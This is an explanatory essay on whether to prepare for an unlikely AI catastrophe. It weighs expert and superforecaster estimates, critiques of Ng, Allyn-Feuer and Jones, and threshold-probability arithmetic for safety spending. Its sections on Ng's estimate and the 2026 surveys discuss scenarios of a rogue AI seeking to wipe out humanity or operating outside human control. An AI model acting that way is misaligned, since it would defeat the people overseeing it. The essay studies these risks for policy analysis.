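# Complacency or preparation: how to treat a possible but unlikely AI catastrophe

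## What are the two attitudes, and what are they attitudes to?

Complacency and preparation are two ways of treating a disaster that could happen but may well not. Towns on rivers face this choice about floods, and governments face it about pandemics. Since the mid-2010s people have had the same argument about artificial intelligence (AI). The feared disaster is that AI systems more capable than people kill everyone or permanently take control of the future from humans. Some of those who fear this accuse the rest of refusing to face the danger. The usual reply is that speculation about the future is a poor guide to what to do today.

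### Transformative AI and existential risk

Transformative AI is AI that changes society about as much as the Industrial Revolution did. The idea comes from Holden Karnofsky's *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2016), written when the grant-maker Open Philanthropy was about to make AI risk a priority. It describes three kinds of system that would probably qualify. The first could do, unaided, all the work of human scientists in developing a technology that then transformed society. The second could do, at roughly human cost, the tasks that accounted for most of the world's full-time jobs in 2016, or for more than half of its total wages. The third would transform society directly, for instance through surveillance or autonomous weapons. A transformative system need not be conscious or match people at everything, so the idea is broader than artificial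 general intelligence (AGI), the usual name for a machine that could do any intellectual task a person can.

Open Philanthropy found that most people took the definition of transformative AI to mean a smaller change than intended, the sort that business writers call a "fourth industrial revolution". It responded with a chart of six measures of human power and well-being across recorded history, in which the change after the first Industrial Revolution is far larger than the changes from the Black Death and both world wars. *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence* (Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone, 2022) tries to clear up this confusion by separating three levels of change, all practically irreversible. "Narrowly transformative" AI would alter one domain, as nuclear weapons altered war. "Transformative" AI would alter most of life, as electricity did. "Radically transformative"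 AI would bring change on the scale of the Industrial Revolution, which is the level Karnofsky had in mind.

An existential risk, following the philosopher Nick Bostrom, is a risk of human extinction or of permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects. The US legal definition, in the U.S. Code's *Domestic Security* (2022), is narrower and covers only extinction. If people survived for ever under the rule of machines, Bostrom would count that as an existential catastrophe. The US statute would put it in the milder category of global catastrophic risk, which covers anything that could seriously set back civilisation worldwide.

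AI counts as transformative if it changes the world about as much as the Industrial Revolution did, whether or not the change is good. It therefore need not bring existential catastrophe. The Industrial Revolution itself left behind a larger and healthier population, and machines could take over most paid work with everyone still alive and in charge. For a catastrophe to follow, people would have to lose control of the systems, for example, or someone would have to use them to kill on a vast scale. Every defence would then have to fail, and the damage would have to be permanent. A person can therefore think transformative AI almost certain and extinction very unlikely. Catastrophe could also come without transformative AI, since a fairly narrow tool might help someone build a terrible pathogen.

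### Four stances and an insult

The contrast between complacency and preparation leaves out two other attitudes, reasoned dismissal and alarm. Complacency is leaving a risk unexamined or unprepared for without good reason. Reasoned dismissal is deciding, after examining a risk, that it does not merit action now. Complacency and reasoned dismissal look the same from outside because in both cases nobody acts. Preparation is spending or acting now to reduce a harm that may never come. Alarm is the belief that the disaster is likely and close, and therefore calls for emergency measures.

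People can prepare for a catastrophe without being alarmed or expecting it to happen. When two US senators proposed a task force on global catastrophes, the Federation of American Scientists' *A Step Forward in Mitigating Existential Threats* argued for it on the grounds that such events may be improbable but would be too severe to ignore.

A good specimen of reasoned dismissal comes from the computer scientist Andrew Ng, who helped start Google Brain and the online course company Coursera. Ng, in *Written Statement of Andrew Ng*, which he gave to a US Senate forum in December 2023, broke an AI takeover into steps and put a number on each:

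- A leading AI system goes rogue and adopts a goal that involves wiping out humanity: less than 1 in 1,000.
- The other leading systems fail to notice or stop it: less than 1 in 100.
- The rogue system gains the means to kill every last person: less than 1 in 100.

Multiplied together, these give 1 chance in 10 million over a century. Ng called the calculation hypothetical and admitted that its assumptions were debatable. The result is sensitive to them: if each step were ten times more likely, it would be 1 in 10,000. The calculation also covers only one route to extinction. Multiplying is valid only if each probability assumes the earlier steps have happened, and a flaw that corrupted one system might well be present in its rivals. Ng still wasn't being complacent, because he had examined the risk, set out his reasons where others could criticize them, and asked Congress to fund government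 agencies to do such estimates properly.

The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus (2026), in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*, reached a similar conclusion in a different way. He examined a book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, the best attempt he knew of to argue that AI would cause human extinction, and thought it gave a weak account of how AI would kill everyone. He also thinks AI is already doing harm and carries many real risks.

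Marcus was responding to new alarm about AI. Jacob Coxon, who had worked at OpenAI and then Anthropic, had just said on television that humans might not be here in five years. Evan Hubinger, who works at Anthropic, publicly supported him and put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade at more than 10%. Hubinger's position is close to the line between alarm and preparation, because someone can hold it and still think survival is much more likely.

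"Ostrich" is a word critics use for people on the other side. The futurist David Wood (2023), in *Ostriches and AGI risks*, applied it to people he had been arguing with on social media. One had told him that the probability of AGI was zero, and another that anybody could just reach for the off switch. Wood wrote that their ignorance bothered him less than their lack of interest in any other possibility, since they declined to read the articles he offered. He paraphrased people he did not name, so his post is better evidence of how the argument felt to him than of how sceptics in general reason. Neither Ng nor Marcus is an ostrich by Wood's own test, though, which is whether someone takes an interest in other possibilities.

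Wood spent most of the essay criticising his own side. He thought campaigners tolerated overconfident predictions from their allies, relied on worn-out thought experiments, such as the AI that destroys the world to make paperclips, and failed to describe believable solutions. He suspected that this last failure led to denial, because people who see no way out of a danger find it easier to decide that it isn't real. (Psychologists also use the term "ostrich effect", for the avoidance of unwelcome information.) Sceptics have their own insult, "doomer", which Marcus uses freely.

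Ostriches don't bury their heads in the sand, according to Live Science's *Do ostriches really bury their heads in the sand?* (Blackman, 2024). They often spot a predator first, and may then respond by flattening themselves on the ground to pass for a rock or a mound. The story may go back to the Roman naturalist Pliny the Elder, though the article says he wrote of bushes, not sand. National Geographic Kids' *Animal Myths Busted* suggests instead that the story comes from ostriches lowering their heads into holes in the ground several times a day to turn their eggs.

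### Two ways of being wrong

People can choose whether to prepare for the danger, but nobody yet knows whether it is real. "Real" here means that the disaster would happen if nobody acted. There are four possible outcomes, because people may or may not prepare and the danger may or may not be real.

| | The danger is real | The danger is not real |
|---|---|---|
| **People prepare** | The harm may shrink or never arrive | False positive: people pay for protection they did not need |
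| **People do not prepare** | False negative: the harm arrives in full | Nobody loses anything |

A false negative means treating a real danger as if it didn't exist, and a false positive means acting against a danger that turns out not to exist. People who warn about AI tend to focus on false negatives, which in the case of extinction would leave nobody to learn from the mistake. False positives also do harm. Ng told the senators that talk of extinction was already putting students off the field, and that large companies were using it to win rules that would shut out smaller competitors. He added that AI helps against other dangers, including pandemics, so slowing it would make people less safe as well as costing money.

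The table shows only results, not the reasoning behind them. Someone who studied the danger for a year and dismissed it is in the same row as someone who never thought about it. If the danger proves unreal, both come out equally well, though the first may have used good judgement and the second was just lucky. People need a way to choose an attitude before they know whether the danger is real.

### Expected value, and what to do without odds

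The standard tool is expected value, which is the sum of each outcome's value multiplied by its probability. For example, suppose a house worth $300,000 has a 1 in 1,000 chance of burning down this year. The owner's expected loss is $300,000 × 0.001, or $300. An insurer has to cover its costs, so it charges more, say $400. An owner who insures is therefore $100 a year worse off on average, in dollars alone.

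Most owners insure anyway, and they are not making a mistake. Losing a home can hurt far more than its price suggests. If the owner would feel the fire as badly as a loss of $600,000, the expected loss is $600 and the policy is a bargain. At no point does the owner have to believe that the house will burn. (How likely a disaster must be before a given precaution pays is a further piece of arithmetic, the threshold probability.)

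Fire insurance differs from preparing for an AI catastrophe in two ways. First, insurance pays out after the loss, and nobody could collect after extinction, so preparing is more like rewiring the house to prevent a fire. Second, insurers can estimate the odds of a fire from records of many past fires, but there are no records of AI catastrophes, and estimates of their probability vary widely. With about 8 billion people alive, Ng's estimate of 1 in 10 million implies 800 expected deaths over a century, while Hubinger's 10% implies 800 million within a decade. Ng's figure covers only one scenario, but that hardly explains a millionfold difference.

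This is the difference between risk, where the odds are known, and deep uncertainty, where people cannot agree on the probabilities or even on the possible outcomes. The *Fourth Assessment Report* (2007) of the IPCC, the United Nations' climate panel, traces the idea to Frank Knight's 1921 work on cases where people know what could happen but have only imprecise probabilities. The current definition in RAND's *Decision Making under Deep Uncertainty* is wider and includes disagreement about how the system works and how to value the possible results. ÓhÉigeartaigh, in *Extinction of the human species*, finds deep uncertainty in every proposed cause of extinction, because each would require events that have been very rare or have never happened.

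Deep uncertainty is easy to confuse with low probability. Someone who says that nobody can know the odds of an AI catastrophe has given no reason to think they are small or large.

### Aliens and Mars

Two comparisons made within a year of each other gave the AI dispute its popular form. In May 2014 the physicists Stephen Hawking, Max Tegmark and Frank Wilczek and the computer scientist Stuart Russell wrote *Transcendence looks at the implications of artificial intelligence* for The Independent. They asked readers to imagine a message from a superior alien civilisation saying it would arrive in a few decades. They thought humanity was treating the approach of AI much as if it had replied, "OK, call us when you get here – we'll leave the lights on". The charge of complacency was made from the start, when CSER, the Cambridge research centre that three of the four advised, announced the article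 under the heading *Complacency in the face of AI risk*.

The article is milder than its reputation. The four said AI could be "the best or worst thing to happen to humanity in history" but gave no odds. They complained that hardly anyone outside a few non-profit institutes was doing serious research on the question, and they proposed asking what people could do now to improve the chances of a good outcome.

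Ng made the comparison in late February 2015, in an interview titled *The case against killer robots* that Robohub carried on the 27th. In Splinter's archived text of the interview, he said he did not work on "preventing AI from turning evil" for the same reason he did not work on "combating overpopulation on the planet Mars". Overpopulation might be a serious problem there centuries from now, once people live on Mars, but "it's just not productive to work on that right now". He thought human-level AI would need significantly different algorithms, because translation systems that had read more text than any person could in a lifetime still translated far worse than people did.

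Ng's line grew blunter as he repeated it. By March 2016, it had become "Worrying about killer robots today is like worrying about overpopulation on Mars" (Fortune, 2016). In *Is AI an existential threat to humanity?*, Ng added that we had not even landed on the planet yet. The original was about what he could usefully work on, while the short version makes worry itself sound silly. Yet at the same 2016 event he said he did not object to other people forming committees to study the matter, though he did not want to sit on one.

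Both comparisons assume an answer to the disputed question of when advanced AI will arrive. The alien comparison assumes an arrival that is certain and within decades, and the Mars comparison assumes a problem that is centuries away. Anyone who accepts the timing will accept the conclusion, but neither comparison gives a reason to accept its timing. Karnofsky made roughly this complaint about Ng in 2016. He thought it plausible that some forms of advanced AI were hundreds of years away, but he had found no systematic argument for the view and knew of many qualified researchers who rejected it.

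Ng has kept the same conclusion while changing his argument for it. In 2015 he argued that a catastrophe was distant, and in 2023 that it was improbable, giving an estimate for the next hundred years. *Andrew Ng calls the AI extinction warnings science fiction* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in September 2026 he described the warnings as "much more science fiction than science" and accused the industry of stoking them to gain publicity and shape regulation.

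People who argue about preparing for an AI catastrophe can disagree about how probable it is, whether a low probability makes it safe to ignore, and whether acting now would help. They often answer one of these questions while their opponents are asking another. On the first, Ng and Hubinger differ by a factor of a million. On the second, the house owner thinks a 1 in 1,000 chance of fire is too high to ignore, though few people would insure against a chance of 1 in 10 million. On the third, Hawking and his co-authors took for granted that acting now would help, but Ng said in 2015 that he did not know how to work on the problem productively, which would be a reason to leave it alone even if the danger were real.

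## Is transformative AI still an unlikely event?

The chance of an AI catastrophe depends mostly on two probabilities: the chance that transformative AI arrives by a given date, and the chance that catastrophe follows if it does. A research group that regularly surveys AI experts asked about both in spring 2026. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the median expert gave an 80% chance that AGI would exist before 2100. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), the median expert gave a 10% chance that AI would kill more than a tenth of humanity by 2100, supposing that AI progressed rapidly up to 2030. Multiplying the two gives the chance that both things happen:

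0.80 × 0.10 = 0.08, or 8%

The result is rough, because the 10% is conditional on rapid progress by 2030, and AGI might arrive much later, when people have had longer to prepare. The multiplication also leaves out any catastrophe that weaker AI might cause. But it shows that people can consider an AI catastrophe unlikely either because they doubt that transformative AI is coming or because they expect it soon and think it will be fairly safe. Rapid progress in AI mainly undermines the first reason.

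### Low estimates from 2022 and 2023

*Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* describes the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the institute ran between June and October 2022. The tournament brought together superforecasters, who have a measured record of unusually accurate short-range forecasts, and experts on particular dangers. The median superforecaster put the risk of human extinction from AI by 2100 at 0.38%, and the median AI expert put it at 3%, according to Karger and colleagues' 2023 report. The participants debated the question at length, but their estimates barely converged.

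Each figure is the product of the two probabilities, so it doesn't show which one the superforecasters thought was low. Someone who expected AGI but thought it almost harmless could have given the same 0.38% as someone who thought AGI would almost certainly never come. Another question gives a hint, because it asked whether Nick Bostrom would affirm by 2030 that AGI existed. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts 9%.

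In *Transformative AGI by 2043 is &lt;1% likely* (2023), Ari Allyn-Feuer, who worked on AI at the drug company GSK, and Ted Sanders, an engineer at OpenAI, considered only whether transformative AI would arrive. They entered the paper in an Open Philanthropy contest whose judges put the chance of AGI by 2043 between 10% and 45%. The contest defined AGI as AI that could do nearly all valuable work at roughly human cost or less. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders took this to mean systems already at work on a large scale, for under $25 an hour. They split the arrival of such systems into ten steps and estimated the probability of each, assuming the earlier steps had succeeded.

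| What has to happen by 2043 | Probability |
|---|---|
| People invent the algorithms | 60% |
| AGI learns faster than humans do | 40% |
| Running it costs under $25 an hour for a human's worth of work | 16% |
| Companies make good, cheap robots in large numbers | 60% |
| Production of chips and electricity grows massively | 46% |
| Regulation does not derail progress | 70% |
| AI itself does not cause a delay | 90% |
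| War does not derail progress | 70% |
| Pandemics do not derail progress | 90% |
| Economic depression does not derail progress | 95% |

The product is 0.4%. Only the $25 cost looks very unlikely, and most of the steps are more likely than not. The product is small because there are ten steps. Ten steps at 58% each would give the same result, and ten at 90% would give only 35%. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders acknowledge that any such method is "almost fated to produce low odds".

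They named two mistakes that could make the total too low. A forecaster might overlook other routes to the same result, or might forget to assume at each step that the earlier steps have succeeded. They believed they had avoided both. For example, they had kept the steps general and had assumed that a world on course for AGI would build chip factories far faster than the world of 2023. These choices had already raised some of their numbers. Still, 46% seems low for chips and power in a world where machines already do a person's work for under $25 an hour, because almost every company would want more of them. Small amounts of caution also add up. A forecaster who writes 95% instead of 99% at each of ten steps cuts the total from 90% to 60%.

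AI has made good progress on the software steps since 2023. AI systems reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025. The research group METR measures the longest software task, in human working time, that an AI model can complete 80% of the time. In May 2026 it reported 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. The 60% estimate for algorithms now looks too low. The 40% estimate for fast learning is harder to judge, since models acquire many skills in training but still learn poorly from later experience. *AI and the Future of National Security* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and colleagues, 2026) lists among current limitations that systems forget old tasks after training on new data.

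Yet progress in software alone doesn't overturn the estimate. With both the algorithms and the fast learning set to 100%, the chain gives only 1.7%, because of the cost of running AGI. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders guessed that AGI would need about as much computation as a human brain, give or take a factor of 10,000. They thought computers were about 100,000 times less efficient than brains and would improve at most a hundredfold in 15 years. Test scores can't show whether these estimates were right. If the cost were also certain to fall far enough, the chain would give 10%, the bottom of the judges' range.

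The 0.4% is an estimate of the chance of AI that is cheap and good at ordinary jobs by 2043, not of the danger from AI. It excludes an expensive superhuman system that can't do ordinary jobs but can do one terrible thing, such as designing a virus to kill everyone. The two men also thought AGI much more likely after 2043. They agreed with the judges that AGI might threaten humanity's existence and was "worth worrying about today", and they rejected the conclusion that a low estimate is a reason to ignore the risk.

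### The burden of proof

Many people feel that a claim as strange as the arrival of transformative AI needs extraordinary evidence. In his 2021 essay *Forecasting transformative AI*, Karnofsky called this a reasonable first reaction and one he had shared. He reasoned that if a claim seems too wild, there is probably some simple way of looking at it that makes it very unlikely. For instance, most start-ups do not become Google, so a founder who predicts that hers will has a lot to prove. Karnofsky then looked for a similar starting point from which to calculate the probability of transformative AI.

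One possible reason to think transformative AI is unlikely this century is that only one century can be the most important in history. Humans have existed for between 500 and 50,000 centuries, depending on who counts as human. If the future is as long as the past, the chance that any given century is the most important is between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100,000. Karnofsky replied that the present is plainly unusual, since the world economy has grown more in the past two centuries than in all earlier history. He conceded that his own estimate for this century, 15% to 30%, was still far above these odds.

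Another way to estimate the chance of transformative AI is from how long people have tried to build AI without producing it. The simplest rule for such cases, Pierre-Simon Laplace's, gives a chance of m ÷ (n + m + 1) that something will happen in the next m years after n years without it. Research began in 1956, so in 2021, after 65 years without success, the rule gave a 15 ÷ 81 chance of success by 2036, or about 19%. After a thousand years without success, it would give 1.5% for the same length of time. Open Philanthropy, which Karnofsky then helped to run, used a more elaborate method and arrived at 8% by 2036 and 20% by 2100. A few decades without success are therefore weak evidence that success is far away.

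Karnofsky took the steadiness of economic growth more seriously. The world economy has grown by a few per cent a year for two centuries, which he said made him especially sceptical of forecasts of transformative AI by 2036. Over thousands of years, though, growth has mostly sped up, and one projection of that longer trend puts explosive growth between 2043 and 2065. He also thought people exaggerated how often AI researchers had wrongly predicted that human-level AI was near, because such expectations had peaked between 1956 and 1973 and then largely faded.

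His own forecast was a chance of more than 10% by 2036, about 50% by 2060 and about two in three by 2100. An obvious weakness of his argument, which he disclosed, is that three of the four analyses he relied on came from his own organisation. I think the argument fairly convincingly removes the presumption that a forecast of 10% or 20% must be absurd, but it can't show that transformative AI is coming. Forecasters now have five more years of evidence about actual AI systems, so the choice of starting point matters less than it did.

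### Forecasts in 2026

Forethought's *Broad Timelines* gives the philosopher Toby Ord's forecast for transformative AI, which he defines as AI that is doubling the rate of scientific progress and could take over the world if its goals were bad. His median year is 2038, and he gives about a 1 in 5 chance that it arrives within five years. His 80% interval runs from 3 to 100 years. Ord thinks the range should be that wide because informed people disagree so much, and he bases planning advice on it.

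Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, is known for expecting AI very soon. He thinks 2028 is the most likely single year for the arrival of AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, but he gives only a 27% chance that it will have arrived by then. His median is 2030, and he gives a 10% chance that it is more than 25 years away. His group reported in its August *Q2.5 2026 timelines update* (2026) that its forecasts had become only slightly shorter. At the slower end, Ord cites Ege Erdil, a co-founder of the research group Epoch AI, whose median for the full automation of remote work is 2045.

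The expert panel expects AGI later still. The Forecasting Research Institute asked when most of its panellists would agree that AGI existed, meaning a commercial system that outperformed 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. The median expert said 2050 and the median superforecaster 2047. Both dates assume that AGI arrives this century, which each group considered 80% likely. The experts' answers therefore imply a roughly 40% chance of AGI by 2050 and a 20% chance by 2039.

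The same experts thought great social change was more likely than AGI. On average, they gave a 35% chance that by 2040 AI would matter at least as much as agriculture did. That outcome is closer to what "transformative" means than passing any test of professional skill.

*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a RAND review from April, found that surveys, prediction markets and models based on computing power had all moved towards earlier dates. In the largest survey of AI researchers, the median year for machines that outperform humans at every task moved from 2060 to 2047 in a single year. That survey dates from 2023, so it predates most of the progress described above. Its results also depend heavily on wording, since the same researchers put the full automation of labour at 2116, 69 years later.

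Tkeshelashvili and colleagues put similar questions to people who work on US national security. They invited 350 people through professional networks, and 111 completed the survey between April and July 2026, 87% of them current or former US government employees. The respondents' median year for AI with human-level knowledge and intelligence in all domains was 2032, and 80% expected it by 2035. The researchers acknowledge that the sample probably contains too many people who already thought AI important. The Future of Life Institute funded the survey, and has also published a call to prohibit superintelligent AI until there is broad scientific agreement that developers can build it safely.

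These forecasts concern different things, so averaging them would make little sense. But transformative AI is not a remote possibility under any of them. Even the expert panel, which has the longest timelines of the 2026 forecasters, gives AGI about a 1 in 5 chance within 13 years.

### How well forecasters have done

Nobody can yet score a forecast of AGI, but many predictions about smaller steps can now be checked. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* checks 38 of the 172 questions from the institute's 2022 tournament. Superforecasters had given AI a 2.3% chance of winning Olympiad gold as early as it did, and experts had given it 8.6%. Across that result and three standard tests of language models, superforecasters gave an average probability of 9.7% to what happened, and experts gave 24.6%.

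The same people expected clean hydrogen to be far cheaper than it turned out to be and machines to remove much more carbon dioxide from the air than they did, so they did not underrate technology in general. Over all 38 questions, superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate.

More recent forecasts have also mostly underestimated AI progress. Benjamin Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored 18 months of predictions in October. Superforecasters and the public had underestimated progress most, and AI experts had underestimated it too. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic, and what they promised within six months tended to take six to 18. In March 2025, Todd himself had estimated what AI would be able to do by the end of 2026 if existing trends continued, and his figures also proved too low.

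The boldest forecasters instead overestimated the pace of progress. Kokotajlo had helped write *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI reaches superintelligence during 2027. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the scenario's pace. In July they raised this estimate to about 75%, which is still very fast.

This record is a good reason to distrust forecasts that put transformative AI far off because they expect AI's abilities to improve slowly. It is weaker evidence about when society will change, because most of the questions concerned test scores. A model can do very well in a mathematics competition long before companies reorganise their work around it.

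### The chance of catastrophe

Forecasters' accuracy about AI's abilities has so far been little help in judging who is right about the danger. The Forecasting Research Institute compared participants' short-range accuracy with their estimates of long-run risks and found correlations close to zero, meaning the most accurate forecasters were not consistently more or less worried than the others. No one has a record of predicting AI catastrophes that could settle the matter, and some critics conclude that estimates of their probability should not guide policy at all.

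Faster progress can still affect the danger indirectly. The experts in the Forecasting Research Institute's panel gave a 2% chance of AI killing more than a tenth of humanity by 2100 if progress up to 2030 was slow, and a 10% chance if it was rapid. Optimists and pessimists agreed that the risk was higher because rapid progress leaves governments and society less time to adapt. A superforecaster who has been surprised by AI's abilities therefore has some reason to raise an old estimate of 0.38%, though how far depends on why it was low.

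Published estimates of the chance of catastrophe also vary because "catastrophe" covers very different events. Axios' *These 5 AI risks have the highest potential for catastrophe* (2026) reported that 272 experts had judged 18 of 24 AI risks to have at least a 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome within five years. A financial loss of more than $100 billion counted as catastrophic. In the Forecasting Research Institute's panel, the median expert gave a 62% chance that by 2050 AI would cause an event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage. The figure for the death of a tenth of humanity by 2050 was 5%, even with rapid AI progress.

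The national security specialists made similar distinctions, and many of them evidently thought humanity could survive losing control of AI. Their median estimate of the chance that AI would operate outside human control within ten years was 33%, though the middle half of the answers ranged from 15% to 75%. Only 26% of them thought AI had at least a 10% chance of killing more than 10 million people before 2050, and most put the chance of human extinction within 50 years below 1%.

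Tkeshelashvili and colleagues also highlighted that 61% of those who answered both questions put the risk of catastrophe at or above the highest level they thought society should accept. Only 56 of the 111 respondents gave usable answers to both, so the 61% is about 34 people. About nine of them chose the same range for the risk and for their limit, which leaves about 25 who clearly thought the risk was too high.

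Further evidence that transformative AI is coming can now add only a limited amount to the estimated chance of catastrophe. In the multiplication at the start, raising the chance of AGI from 80% to 100% would raise the chance of catastrophe from 8% to 10%. With the chance of AGI still at 80%, lowering the chance of harm from 10% to 1% would cut the chance of catastrophe to 0.8%, and the forecasting record gives little help in choosing between 10% and 1%.

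## Does a small chance of catastrophe justify preparing for it?

Someone who puts the chance of catastrophe at 1%, or at 0.1%, still has to decide whether that is high enough to act on. No single cut-off works for every danger, because the decision also depends on how bad the outcome would be. Most people would go ahead with a picnic despite a 1% chance of rain but would refuse to board an aircraft with a 1% chance of crashing.

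The philosopher Huw Price, a former academic director of CSER, turned this thought into a slogan. In *Big Bang, Low Bar*, Price (2023) argued that the worse a possible outcome is, the less probable it must be before anyone can safely ignore it. He wanted the phrase to become as familiar as "correlation is not causation", so that others would correct anyone who forgot the principle.

### Who has to prove what

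Price drew on the philosopher Heather Douglas's work on inductive risk, the risk of being wrong when accepting or rejecting a claim on incomplete evidence. She holds that the amount of evidence people should demand depends on how bad a mistake would be. Emergency rooms treat many patients as possible heart attack victims, knowing that most are false alarms, because a missed heart attack can kill. Criminal courts, by contrast, put the burden of proof on the prosecution because they would rather let some guilty people go than convict innocent ones.

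Price thought that wrongly dismissing a risk of extinction is so much worse than raising a false alarm that the burden of proof falls on whoever wants to dismiss it. He was mainly criticizing a 2023 editorial in *Nature* that told people to stop talking about an AI doomsday and contrasted "fearmongering narratives" with discussion of "actual risks". The editorial also held that such talk distracts from present harms, which is a separate dispute. Price replied that the journal could not have had the expertise to rule the danger out with the certainty required, when leading researchers such as Stuart Russell took it seriously. He took no side on whether the danger was real, and he accepted that there were major figures in both camps. In *Reasoning through arguments against taking AI safety seriously*, Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern AI, likewise wants very strong evidence before anyone concludes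 that there is nothing to worry about.

Price used commercial aviation to suggest a very crude upper limit on the acceptable risk from an AI that threatened the species. Airlines make about 100,000 flights a day, and he assumed about three serious accidents a year, which gives a limit of roughly 1 in 10 million, the chance of a serious accident on any one flight.

Andrew Ng also happens to put the chance that a rogue AI wipes out humanity within a century at 1 in 10 million. He would barely pass Price's test, provided that estimate is right. But Price also asked whether people who dismiss the danger have allowed for the chance that they are wrong. Suppose there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that Ng's reasoning contains a serious mistake, and that the true risk in that case is 1%. That possibility alone adds 1 in 100,000 to the risk, which is 100 times Ng's estimate.

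The aviation comparison is loose. Airlines take the risk of a flight millions of times a year, whereas humanity might take the risk of building superhuman AI only once. An air crash also kills a few hundred people at most. If the bar should fall in proportion to the number of deaths, then for 8 billion people it should be about 40 million times lower than for 200, or 1 in 400 trillion. Nobody can estimate probabilities that finely, and almost any doomsday scenario would clear that bar.

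Price's asymmetry also depends on what people propose to do. Reading the evidence and funding some researchers take little time and money, so a small probability is enough to justify them. Halting AI could mean losing a great deal, including any cures that AI would have found, and a false positive would then be a serious mistake. The slogan helps people decide whether to take a risk seriously, but not how much to spend on it.

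### The threshold probability

The threshold probability fills that gap. Suppose that a precaution costs C, that the disaster would cause a loss of L, and that the precaution removes a share r of the risk. If the probability of the disaster is p, the expected loss without the precaution is pL. With the precaution it falls to (1 − r)pL, a saving of rpL. The precaution is worth its cost if the saving is larger than C, which happens when p is above

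p* = C ÷ (r × L)

To apply the formula to deaths, someone has to put a price on a life. US government agencies use about $10 million, which they estimate from what people pay to avoid small risks. If 10,000 people would each pay $1,000 to avoid a 1 in 10,000 chance of dying, together they would pay $10 million to prevent an average of one death.

Now take a $10 billion AI safety programme, and count only the lives of 330 million Americans. The loss is 330 million × $10 million, or $3.3 quadrillion. If the programme would remove a tenth of the risk, the threshold is

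$10 billion ÷ (0.1 × $3.3 quadrillion) = 0.00003, or about 1 in 33,000

If it would remove only one ten-thousandth of the risk, the threshold is a thousand times higher, at about 3%.

| Share of the risk that the programme removes | Threshold probability |
|---|---|
| 10% | 1 in 33,000 |
| 1% | 1 in 3,300 |
| 0.1% | 1 in 330 |
| 0.01% | 1 in 33, or about 3% |

Two people can therefore agree that the chance of catastrophe is 1% and still disagree about whether the programme is worth funding. It is worth $3.3 trillion, or 330 times its cost, if it removes a tenth of the risk, but only $3.3 billion, or a third of its cost, if it removes a ten-thousandth. At the 0.38% chance that superforecasters gave in 2022, the programme has to remove only about 0.08% of the risk to pay for itself. On Ng's estimate, removing the entire risk would be worth only $330 million, which is less than the programme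 costs.

Nobody has measured how much any AI safety programme reduces the risk of catastrophe. Researchers might find a reliable way to control advanced systems, or they might find nothing. Their work might also make AI more useful and so hasten its arrival, which could increase the risk. The case for preparing therefore depends as much on whether the measures work as on how likely the disaster is.

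The formula simplifies in other ways too. C has to include any benefits of AI that the precaution delays or prevents. A programme that passes the test may still be a worse use of $10 billion than vaccines. A loss of $3.3 quadrillion is more than 100 times what the United States produces in a year, so the figure makes sense for pricing small changes in risk, but no one could pay it. The example also leaves out everyone who lives abroad and everyone not yet born, and counting them would strengthen the case for the precaution.

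### What the economic estimates assume

In *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, the catastrophic-risk researcher Carl Shulman and the philosopher Elliott Thornley do a calculation of this kind for a US government programme against nuclear war, engineered pandemics and AI disasters. They start from Toby Ord's published risk estimates, which imply that the average American has about a 1% chance of dying in one of these catastrophes within a decade, roughly ten times the chance of dying in a car accident. Shulman and Thornley expect the programme to cost less than $400 billion over ten years and to lower the chance of a catastrophe by at least 0.1 percentage points. That would save 181,500 American lives on average.

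They then chose cautious values for everything else. They valued each life at $7 million, the bottom of the Department of Transportation's range, and discounted the benefits at 7% a year for ten years. The benefits still come to $646 billion, well above the cost. With assumptions they consider more reasonable, the benefits are over 20 times the cost.

The weak point is the figure of 0.1 percentage points, which they present as a judgement. They ask readers to imagine a huge set of worlds that fit the present evidence, and to agree that the programme would prevent a catastrophe in at least 1 in 1,000 of them. This amounts to an assumption about r. Most of the money would go on pandemics, and at most $10 billion on AI safety and governance. On the same cautious values, that $10 billion would pay for itself if it cut the chance of catastrophe by about 1 in 65,000.

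In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, the Stanford economist Charles Jones (2025) used Covid-19 as a benchmark. The United States in effect gave up about 4% of its output to limit a disease with a death rate of about 0.3%. Jones asked what a similar attitude to AI would imply, counting only people alive today. If a life is valued at $10 million, avoiding a 1% chance of death is worth $100,000 to each person, which is more than the country's annual output per head of about $85,000.

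Jones then built a model in which AI has a 1% chance of killing everyone after ten years. Spending can remove at most half of that risk, and spending an entire year's national output would remove half of the removable part. Under these assumptions, the best policy is to spend 15.8% of output every year for the decade. The best level of spending falls to zero if the risk is 0.1%, or if spending is only a fifth as effective. Jones also ran the model 10 million times with varying assumptions, including a risk anywhere from zero to 2%. The best level averaged 8.1% of output, but it was zero in a third of the runs.

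These percentages look too high even on Jones's own figures. Spending 15.8% of output for ten years comes to about $134,000 a person. In the model, this lowers each person's risk of death from 1% to 0.67%, which is worth about $33,000 at $10 million a life. The model seems to include ten years of the spending's effects but only one year of its cost. The threshold formula also suggests the percentages are too high. If $85,000 a person removes a quarter of the risk, the threshold is $85,000 ÷ (0.25 × $10 million), or 3.4%, well above the 1% that Jones assumed. Even for the first dollars spent, which reduce the risk most, the threshold is about 2.5%. Jones's simpler point, that people should be willing to pay a lot to eliminate a 1% risk of death, still holds. But the model doesn't show that they could do so at a price worth paying.

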